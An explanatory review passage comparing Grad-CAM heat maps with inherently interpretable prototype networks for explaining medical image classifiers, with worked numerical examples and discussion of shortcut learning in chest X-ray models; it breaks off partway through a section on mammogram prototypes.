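# Grad-CAM heat maps and inherently interpretable models for explaining clinical image classifiers

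## What an image classifier outputs and what it means to explain it

A clinical image classifier takes a medical image, such as an X-ray, a scan, a skin photograph or a picture of the retina, and computes how likely the image is to show a given disease. Most classifiers are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following, and it usually outputs a score with no explanation.

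Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is to add a heat map after the classifier has made its prediction. This is a coloured overlay intended to mark the image regions that mattered for the prediction, and Grad-CAM is the most common method for drawing it. The other is to build the classifier from parts that a person can inspect, so that the explanation is part of how it computes the prediction. People disagree about whether medicine needs either. Some argue that clinicians must have a reason for each individual case, and others that thorough clinical testing does more for patients than an explanation could. The practical question is whether an explanation helps a clinician decide whether to accept the classifier's suggestion for a particular patient.

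Many products raise that question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. That version covers decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The total is approximate. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the list is not comprehensive and that staff find devices mainly through AI-related terms in public summaries. "Radiology" here means the FDA panel that reviewed the device, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) notes about an earlier count. Authorisation does not show that hospitals use a product. The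 list also includes software that does things other than classification, such as planning a procedure.

### From pixels to a flag

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from American hospitals. Before this kind of network processes an X-ray of a patient with a cough and a fever, software shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards much of the fine detail. The network is a standard design called DenseNet-121, with just under seven million adjustable numbers. The small format suits it because its first round of training used everyday photographs.

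The pixels then pass through a long series of layers, each of which responds to patterns in the previous layer's output. In this network, the series outputs 1,024 feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. The grid has seven rows and seven columns, so each cell covers a sizeable patch of the chest. Training alone determines which pattern each map responds to, and radiologists may have no name for that pattern.

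From these maps the network computes a class score for pneumonia, a single number that is also called a logit. In the plainest version of the design it averages each map over the 49 cells, multiplies each average by a weight learned for pneumonia, and adds up the results:

s = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

Here s is the class score, a₁ is the average of the first feature map, w₁ is its weight for pneumonia, and b is a constant. (Zech and colleagues put one small extra layer between the averages and the class score.) A network for several findings uses the same maps with different weights for each finding. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts the class score into a probability between 0 and 1. A class score of 0 becomes 50%, and 1.5 becomes 82%.

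In the last step, the classifier flags any image whose probability is above a chosen cut-off. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off at each hospital to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases there, as a screening programme might, but this also produced false alarms. When they tested a model trained on images from two hospital systems, 49% of its flags were correct at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.5% were correct at the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Much of the gap came from how common the disease was, since 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

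Suppose the screen shows "pneumonia, 82%" for a film that the clinician had read as clear. The network has responded either to a faint shadow that the clinician missed or to something irrelevant, and the clinician cannot tell which from the number. Nor does the number identify an area of the film to check or a finding to dispute. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, compare it to a pathology report that consists of the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%. They add that the probability expresses how strongly a model favours an answer, not how reliable the answer is, and that a wrong prediction can carry a high probability. The clinician also cannot assume that 82 of every 100 patients with this score have pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues moved models between Mount Sinai and the NIH, the stated probabilities no longer matched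 the observed frequencies.

### Right answers from the wrong cues

A bare score troubles people partly because a high success rate does not guarantee that the network has learned to recognize the disease. Several studies from 2018 onwards showed that networks can succeed by using shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not the disease.

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models had learned to tell hospitals apart. The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on images from two hospital systems, NIH and Mount Sinai, reached 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by which hospital they attended scored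 0.861, which makes the 0.931 less impressive. A network trained to identify the hospital system from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field to mark left or right, but the identifying information was rarely confined to one place. When the image was divided into a grid of 49 cells, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

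To test whether the models exploited this shortcut, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of the patients in each half had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the shortcut, because the team deliberately changed only how useful it was.

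Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays of infected patients, so they took those from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 COVID-19 images from scientific figures and websites with the NIH's archive of 112,120 chest X-rays. Any systematic difference between the two sources then predicted the disease perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three worked, that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise datasets without learning any pathology.

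The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the models relied on the side markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and they changed more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that models can also use shortcuts with no specific location, such as an X-ray's overall contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings.

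The shortcut most clearly dangerous to patients involves pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH archive and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure hid this gap because 80% of the positive test cases had a drain. The network therefore performed worse on the group that includes untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal.

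Treated cases may also be larger and easier to see, so the difference between the two groups does not prove that the network used the drain. Later work makes the drain a more likely explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women was no longer statistically significant once the proportion of drains was balanced.

Shortcuts remain a problem. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) describes a pooled collection of retinal photographs in which the width of the image file alone separated diabetic eye disease from everything else in 11,221 of 11,223 images. A related problem, which also affects newer kinds of model, is that average accuracy can hide failures on particular diagnoses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) documents such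 failures in models that take images and text and answer in text.

These cases made explanation seem urgent, and DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. But the cases can also support a call for more external testing. Zech and colleagues called heat maps inexact and asked for prospective testing at many sites. Heat maps helped both teams locate the shortcuts, but comparing results between hospitals had already exposed the failures, and a radiologist's review of the mistakes revealed the chest drain shortcut. External testing can still miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that some potential ones, such as the patient's sex and position, carry over to other hospitals, where a model that relies on them would still appear to work.

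### Three distinctions

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists two standard ways to sort explanations, one of which is by when the explanation is produced. A post-hoc explanation comes from running a separate procedure on a finished model. Grad-CAM, which weights the last feature maps by their average effect on the class score, is a post-hoc method. An inherently interpretable model computes its prediction from parts meant for inspection, for instance by comparing regions of the image with stored examples or by predicting named clinical features first. Aktas and colleagues note that post-hoc methods dominate in practice because many of the tools already in radiology departments are black boxes.

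Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one patient's image, while a global explanation describes how the model works across cases. For example, a pneumothorax model's reliance on chest drains is a global fact. A clinician who knows it has good reason to distrust a "no pneumothorax" result for someone who has just arrived in the emergency department without a drain. But it doesn't establish what the model used for any particular patient, which only a correct local explanation could show.

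Judging whether an explanation is correct requires distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a clinician expects to see. An explanation can have either one without the other.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The classifier responded to a white patch in the right lower lung, and the map marks the patch. | The classifier detected a pneumothorax by its chest drain, but the map marks the edge of the collapsed lung. |
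| **Implausible** | A COVID-19 classifier responded to the letter R that marks the patient's right side, and the map marks the letter. | The classifier responded to the white patch in the lung, but the map marks an empty corner of the film. |

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a real case in which a Grad-CAM map put heavy weight on the letter R in the X-ray of a COVID-19 patient. Such a map reflects badly on the classifier but is useful, because anyone who sees it will ask what the classifier has learned. A map that highlights an empty corner at least makes people suspicious, although the classifier they suspect was working properly.

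A plausible but unfaithful map is the hardest kind to notice. Clinicians can judge plausibility by looking, but to judge faithfulness they must compare the map with the model's computation, for example by altering the image and watching the score, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. The map over the collapsed lung looks the same whether the network used the lung or the drain. It also matches what the clinician already believes, so nothing prompts them to check it. Aktas and colleagues similarly warn that when two explanation methods disagree, a reader who picks the map that matches clinical intuition is confirming their own opinion instead of checking the model.

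### Who wants the explanation

How much an unfaithful map matters depends on who is looking at it. A developer wants to find shortcuts before release, and has thousands of images, plenty of time and the freedom to alter the model. A regulator needs enough information to judge whether a product is safe for its stated purpose. According to Aktas and colleagues' summary of the transparency principles issued in 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts ask for a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and for information about the model itself where appropriate. A hospital buyer needs to know whether the product will work on the hospital's own scanners and patients. All three are asking about the model in general, and can compare a misleading map with other evidence.

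A clinician reading an image on screen has one image, one patient and usually a few minutes, with no way to retrain the network or run a swap test. The clinician has to accept the classifier's suggestion, reject it or look again. The dispute over heat maps and interpretable models is about this user's needs. A physician may also sit on the purchasing committee or report faults to the manufacturer, but those are separate tasks with different needs. A collection of heat maps that lets a developer discover that the network depends on side markers may be no help to a radiologist with a single film.

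## The case for Grad-CAM heat maps on existing classifiers

Grad-CAM adds a location in the image to a classifier's score, and it works on networks that are already trained. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand for a very small network, and doing so is the easiest way to see what the heat map's colours mean.

### How Grad-CAM draws the map

Grad-CAM grew out of an earlier method called class activation mapping. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wanted to find objects in everyday photographs with networks that had learned only from labels such as "dog", without boxes showing where the dogs were. Their networks ended in the plain design described earlier, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. Averaging discards the positions, but the feature maps still contain them. Zhou and colleagues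 therefore applied the same weights to the maps themselves. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and wₖ is that map's weight for the class, the class activation map is

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)

where Σₖ means "add up over all the feature maps". A cell gets a high value when patterns that count in favour of the class are strong there. On a standard test of locating objects, the method had an error rate of 37.1%. AlexNet, a network that had learned from boxes, had 34.2%.

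The drawback was that many networks of the time did not end this way. After the last feature maps, they had further layers that mixed all the positions together. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with an averaging step and retrained the network. This usually lowered accuracy by 1–2%, but the drop was larger for AlexNet. The share of images whose correct label was missing from its top five predictions rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, and fell to 20.9% only after the team added two layers.

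Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to leave the network alone. They calculate each map's weight from gradients instead of reading it from the final layer. The gradient for a cell measures how quickly the class score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Training software computes gradients routinely, so they are available whatever layers follow the feature maps. For one image and one finding, the procedure is:

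1. Run the image through the network, and keep the last feature maps and the class score s.
2. Work backwards from s to get the gradient for every cell, and average the gradients over the N cells of each map: αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Multiply each feature map by its average gradient αₖ and add the maps together.
4. Set negative values to zero, which gives the heat map L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)).
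5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, scale the colours to the highest value, and lay the result over the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last feature maps as the best compromise between meaning and position. Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to simpler local patterns, and the heat maps got worse as the team used earlier layers. They dropped negative values because, in a photograph of several objects, a cell that counts against "cat" probably belongs to something else, such as a dog. Keeping these values raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%.

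Grad-CAM heat maps are computed on a coarse grid. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels and got feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about 4 centimetres each way on a film 40 centimetres wide. Enlarging the map to fit the X-ray produces the smooth contours that a clinician sees, but adds no detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used maps of 14 by 14 cells to train a program to outline objects, it missed some bicycles, and they suspected that the grid was too coarse for such thin shapes.

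Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, have no feature maps of this sort. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Chapagai and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, which divided the X-ray into a 20 by 20 grid of patches and used 768 numbers for each. To apply Grad-CAM, they treated each position in the list as a feature map with 400 cells, weighted it by its gradients summed over the patches, added up the results and kept the positive part. Although the grid was finer, the maps were spread almost evenly across the image, and the team relied on two other explanation methods for this network. One likely reason for the even spread is that, by the last layers, the token for one patch may hold information about distant patches. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable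 Computer Vision* that older networks are built to combine information from nearby parts of the image, while transformers also relate distant parts through a mechanism called attention.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy pneumonia classifier has only two feature maps, each with four cells. One map records white patches and has a weight of 1.5. The other records clear lung and has a weight of −0.5, because clear lung counts against pneumonia. The constant b is 0.2.

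| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-patch feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear-lung feature map | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Class activation map | 6 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM before step 4 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both feature maps have an average of 1, so the class score is 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 77%. The class activation map has 1.5 × 4 = 6 in the top left cell and −0.5 × 2 = −1 in each of the bottom cells. Its values add up to 4, which is the number of cells times the score without its constant, 4 × (1.2 − 0.2).

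Raising one cell of a feature map by 1 raises that map's average by a quarter. The gradients are therefore 0.375 and −0.125, a quarter of the weights, and every value in the Grad-CAM map is a quarter of its value in the class activation map. Step 4 then removes the bottom row. The clinician sees only a hot spot at the top left, although the clear lung below reduced the probability from 85% to 77%.

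The missing evidence can greatly affect the prediction. If the weight for clear lung were −2.5, the score would be −0.8 and the probability 31%, yet the Grad-CAM map would be identical. Dropping negative values makes sense for outlining a cat in a photograph that also contains a dog, but it is harder to justify when a clinician is weighing evidence for and against one disease. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a separate map of the regions that count against the class. In the toy example, this second map would mark the two bottom cells, but the usual overlay does not include it.

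The colours also don't show how strong the evidence is, because software normally scales each map to its own maximum. If both weights were a tenth as large, the score would fall to 0.3 and the probability to 57%. The hottest cell would fall from 1.5 to 0.15 but would still be bright red, and the two maps would look the same.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

The sum in the example came out as it did because of a general rule. It holds for any network that averages its last feature maps over N cells and passes the averages through a single linear layer. The class score of such a network is

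s = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The additions can be done in any order, so the sum over feature maps can come first:

s − b = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j) = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j)

Multiplying by N gives the identity:

Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = N(s − b)

In these networks the gradient is wₖ/N in every cell, so αₖ is also wₖ/N, and Grad-CAM is the positive part of the class activation map divided by N. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that the two methods use the same weights up to this constant factor. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by N, it differed from the class activation map by at most 0.000015, compared with a highest value of about 31.

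The class activation map is the class score spread out over the image. Chapagai and colleagues call it a spatial rearrangement of the evidence, not an independent measurement. The score and the map come from the same feature maps and weights, so a bright spot does not corroborate a high score, though a clinician might read the two as separate findings that agree. If the network has mistaken a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, the fold raises the score and also appears bright on the map.

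The map does add the location, which the score lacks. A radiologist who looks at the bright spot and recognises a skin fold has learned something useful. But the radiologist has to make that check by reading that part of the film, since the map only shows where to look.

The identity also helps defenders of heat maps answer the common objection that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does. For a network of this design, the full class activation map is an exact breakdown of the score by grid cell. Information is lost later, when software removes the negative values and rescales the rest. This exactness is not guaranteed for networks with more layers after the feature maps. For them, the averaged gradient is only a linear approximation, and the averaging can obscure which cells mattered, a problem that HiResCAM, a later variant, tries to avoid.

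### The case for using it

The practical argument for Grad-CAM is strong because it does not alter the network, so the predictions stay the same and earlier tests of the model's accuracy still apply. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the original version of VGG-16, a standard network, mislabelled 30.4% of test photographs, compared with 33.4% for a version rebuilt and retrained for class activation mapping. This advantage depends on the network's design. DenseNet-121 already ends in averaging and a linear layer, so class activation mapping can also explain it without retraining.

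Grad-CAM is also fast because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Covering one patch of the image after another and recording how the score changes is a more direct way to find out which regions matter, but it requires a new forward pass for every patch. Score-CAM, one of Grad-CAM's successors, avoids gradients by masking the image with each feature map and scoring the result, which takes more than a thousand forward passes for one X-ray with DenseNet-121. In a review of 57 papers on this family of methods, Eshghi and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are fast and flexible. They also warn that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes, which is not necessarily how much a region contributed to it.

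Without a heat map, hospitals often have no explanation of a classifier's output. Replacing a working classifier with an inherently interpretable one means developing, testing and authorising a new product, while a manufacturer can add Grad-CAM to the existing classifier. The hospital usually cannot add it itself, because the calculation needs the feature maps and gradients inside the software.

A heat map then lets the clinician quickly check where the classifier is focusing. On the film that the clinician had read as clear and the classifier scored at 82%, the map might mark the lung behind the heart, where shadows are easy to miss, and the clinician can look there again. If it marks the shoulder instead, the clinician has a reason to doubt the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends Grad-CAM as the natural first choice for seeing where a model is focusing,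 and notes that heat maps may suit radiologists because they show findings in place on the image. For this use, the map only has to be right about the location often enough to justify a second look, even if it doesn't explain the diagnosis.

Developers can also use the heat maps to find and correct bias in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% on the final test. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender as a shortcut. The team then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more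 balanced test.

Heat maps can help developers find out why a classifier makes mistakes. In this case, the maps suggested an explanation for a known weakness, and the team confirmed it by counting the pictures and retraining the classifier. This worked because the shortcut was in a specific part of the image, unlike shortcuts such as an X-ray's overall contrast.

The philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend these explanations even when they are only approximate. They observe that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on them anyway. They add that science makes good use of models and idealisations that are literally false. On their view, an explanation is useful if it gives clinicians a functional understanding of the system, meaning they can predict how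 its output would change with a different input. It can also help clinicians justify a decision, especially alongside information about how the developers built the system and how reliable it is.

The comparison with human experts is imperfect, since a clinician can ask a colleague a follow-up question. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment on finding lung lesions in chest X-rays, in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone. They acknowledge other experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance or made results worse, and call for research on when explanations help. They conclude that heat maps are one useful tool among several, and that it is a mistake to reject them for failing to solve the whole problem.

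### The original experiments with people

Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, ran two experiments on whether the maps help people. Both tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heat map that appears on clinical images. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heat map by a much finer map of the individual pixels that influence the score, so it shows details such as a cat's stripes instead of a coloured cloud.

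The experiment on telling objects apart used photographs containing exactly two kinds of object. The team drew a visualisation for one kind and asked 43 online workers which object it showed. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with the fine pixel map alone. Adding Grad-CAM made the pictures more specific to one object, although the workers still got almost four in ten wrong. The medical equivalent would be a test of whether readers can tell a map for pneumonia from a map for an enlarged heart on the same film.

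The trust experiment compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. For each photograph, 54 workers saw a visualisation from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and 2 clearly more. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the fine pixel map alone. People could thus identify the better network from the explanations, but they could do so almost as well without Grad-CAM's contribution.

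The team used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, to separate the quality of the explanations from the accuracy of the predictions. This was sensible for comparing networks, but it meant that participants never had to spot a wrong prediction, which clinicians must do. The participants were also members of the public looking at everyday objects, not clinicians looking at scans. The experiments support using the maps to choose between models, which is closer to a developer's task than to a clinician's.

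Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs, recording how the score changed, and comparing the result with the heat maps. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the regions in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Agreement was weak for Grad-CAM, at 0.254, but higher than for class activation mapping (0.208) and the fine pixel map (0.168).

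### Wide use, little measurement

Medical researchers adopted Grad-CAM despite this thin evidence. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025) calls it "the de facto standard for medical images". *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* (2026) says it is popular because it requires no change to the network. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) found visual methods such as Grad-CAM in 163 of 305 studies with post-hoc explanations. It adds that researchers want to build confidence by showing that the network's decisions line up with a radiologist's reasoning. That motive favours maps that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the network.

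The share of studies that use Grad-CAM varies by field. Of 32 studies of three-dimensional scans in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026), 21 used Grad-CAM or a related method. That review focused on explanation methods, and broader reviews find less use. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026), 47 of 127 studies included an explanation, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), only 40 of 213 studies included any explanation. These figures come from published research and do not show how many hospital products display a heat map.

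Few studies that include heat maps measure how good they are. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of 490 radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 used some form of explanation, most often class activation mapping (117 studies). Only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

More recent reviews suggest that practice has improved unevenly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 studies, all of which offered some kind of explanation. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. Clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies, but only six formally compared the explanations with marked regions or used a similar test of location. None tested faithfulness, and one measured clinicians'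 trust.

Fetal ultrasound has a better record. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of programs that recognise standard views of the fetus. Methods of the Grad-CAM family appeared in 48 of them, and 22 studies reported a numerical test of faithfulness. That count is generous, because one of the most common tests, the hit rate, measures agreement with an expert's marking rather than with the network's computation. Only four of the 78 tested the explanations on users and found that they improved clinicians' decisions or helped clinicians judge when to trust the program.

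## The case for classifiers that are interpretable by design

The best-known argument for building interpretable classifiers, instead of adding heat maps to finished ones, is in Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). The paper covers criminal justice and lending as well as medicine.

### Rudin's argument

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

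1. If a separate explanation matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A separate explanation of a black box is therefore wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.
3. Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. A heat map shows where the network found its evidence, but not what it did with it.
4. An inherently interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.
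5. For most high-stakes tasks, developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
6. Developers should therefore build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

Rudin uses "explanation" mainly to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it misrepresents the original in the other 10%, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are has reason to doubt it in every case. The imitation can also match the original's outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the original uses race too.

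This reasoning fits heat maps less well, because a heat map does not imitate the classifier or make predictions of its own, and for some networks the full class activation map is exact. A more serious objection is that heat maps leave too much out. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so neither can explain why the network would choose one label over the other. A clinician could face the same problem with a white patch in the lung, because a bright spot over the patch is compatible with pneumonia, a tumour or collapsed tissue.

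Rudin's claim that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes has the least support for images. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from interpreting the results, which allowed it to correct the data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image classification much more accurate, but argues that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into these networks without losing that accuracy.

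A theoretical argument supports the hope that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls the collection of models that fit a dataset about equally well its Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model. But the set may not be large for a given medical task, and even if it contains an interpretable model, developers may not be able to find it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and transparency as increasingly contested.

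Only the point about a perfect imitation is a matter of logic. Researchers need experiments to determine how often explanations are wrong, whether heat maps for rival diagnoses look alike, and how much accuracy an interpretable design loses. They also need to test whether clinicians can understand the parts of an interpretable model and make better decisions by inspecting them, because the argument applies to a clinic only if they can.

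Rudin also says developers avoid these models because they take more computation and expert knowledge to build, and because a company may earn less from a model that anyone can read. Rudin answers that in high-stakes work a flawed model costs more than this extra work, and suggests a rule against using a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

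An interpretable classifier can make it easier for clinicians to combine its score with information it lacks. American judges use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of another arrest, and must combine it with the seriousness of the current crime. The score ignores that seriousness, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. A clinician may likewise know from an old X-ray that a shadow is a scar, but a score of 82% alone doesn't show how much the scar contributed. If the classifier showed the contributions it added up to get the score, the clinician could discount the scar's.

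### Prototype networks

Rudin decides what "interpretable" should mean for images by considering how experts explain their own judgements. They point to part of a picture and say what it resembles. *This Looks Like That* (2018), by Chen, Li and colleagues including Rudin, introduces ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images in this way.

ProtoPNet begins like an ordinary classifier and turns the image into feature maps, here on a grid of seven by seven cells. Reading one cell's value in every map gives a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, that describes that part of the image. A prototype is a list of the same length that comes from a training image. To classify a new image, the network goes through four steps:

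1. It computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each cell, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
2. It converts each squared distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity on the grid.
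4. It multiplies these similarities by weights, adds them up to get a class score for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a toy model for breast masses has one malignant and one benign prototype, and ε is 0.0001. The squared distance to the best match is 0.1 for the malignant prototype and 4 for the benign one. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other.

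| | Malignant prototype | Benign prototype | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.1 | 4 | |
| Similarity | 2.40 | 0.22 | |
| Contribution to "malignant" | 2.40 | −0.11 | 2.29 |
| Contribution to "benign" | −1.20 | 0.22 | −0.98 |

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Here the difference is about 3.3, which gives a 96% probability of malignancy. The radiologist can see that this probability depends almost entirely on one resemblance, and can compare the two patches side by side. If the squared distance to the malignant prototype had been 1 instead of 0.1, the similarity would have been 0.69 and the probability 67%.

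The prototypes start as arbitrary lists of numbers that don't correspond to any picture. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the network so that every training image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class, while all its cells stay far from the prototypes of other classes. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class, a step called projection. Each prototype is now a piece of a training image that the software can display. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection does not change a correct prediction with a clear enough lead if the prototypes move only a little.

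The weights of 1 and −0.5 in the example are ProtoPNet's starting values. The last stage of training adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning of the form "this is benign because it does not look malignant".

Chen and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the network computed a similarity score of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored woodpecker head, and 4.392 between its wing and a stored wing. A class activation map would typically highlight the whole bird. ProtoPNet shows both where a part is and which stored part it resembles, which partly answers Rudin's complaint about heat maps. However, it does not show whether the two heads match in colour, texture or shape.

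### Prototypes for mammograms

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, again including Rudin, adapted ProtoPNet to breast masses in *IAIA-BL* (2021). They pointed out that radiologists recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of malignancy. The recommendation is the same whether a model outputs 5% or 95%, so a probability alone does little to help with the decision. They wanted the model to describe the mass's margin too, because radiologists already use margins in their reports. A margin can be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with fine lines radiating outwards).

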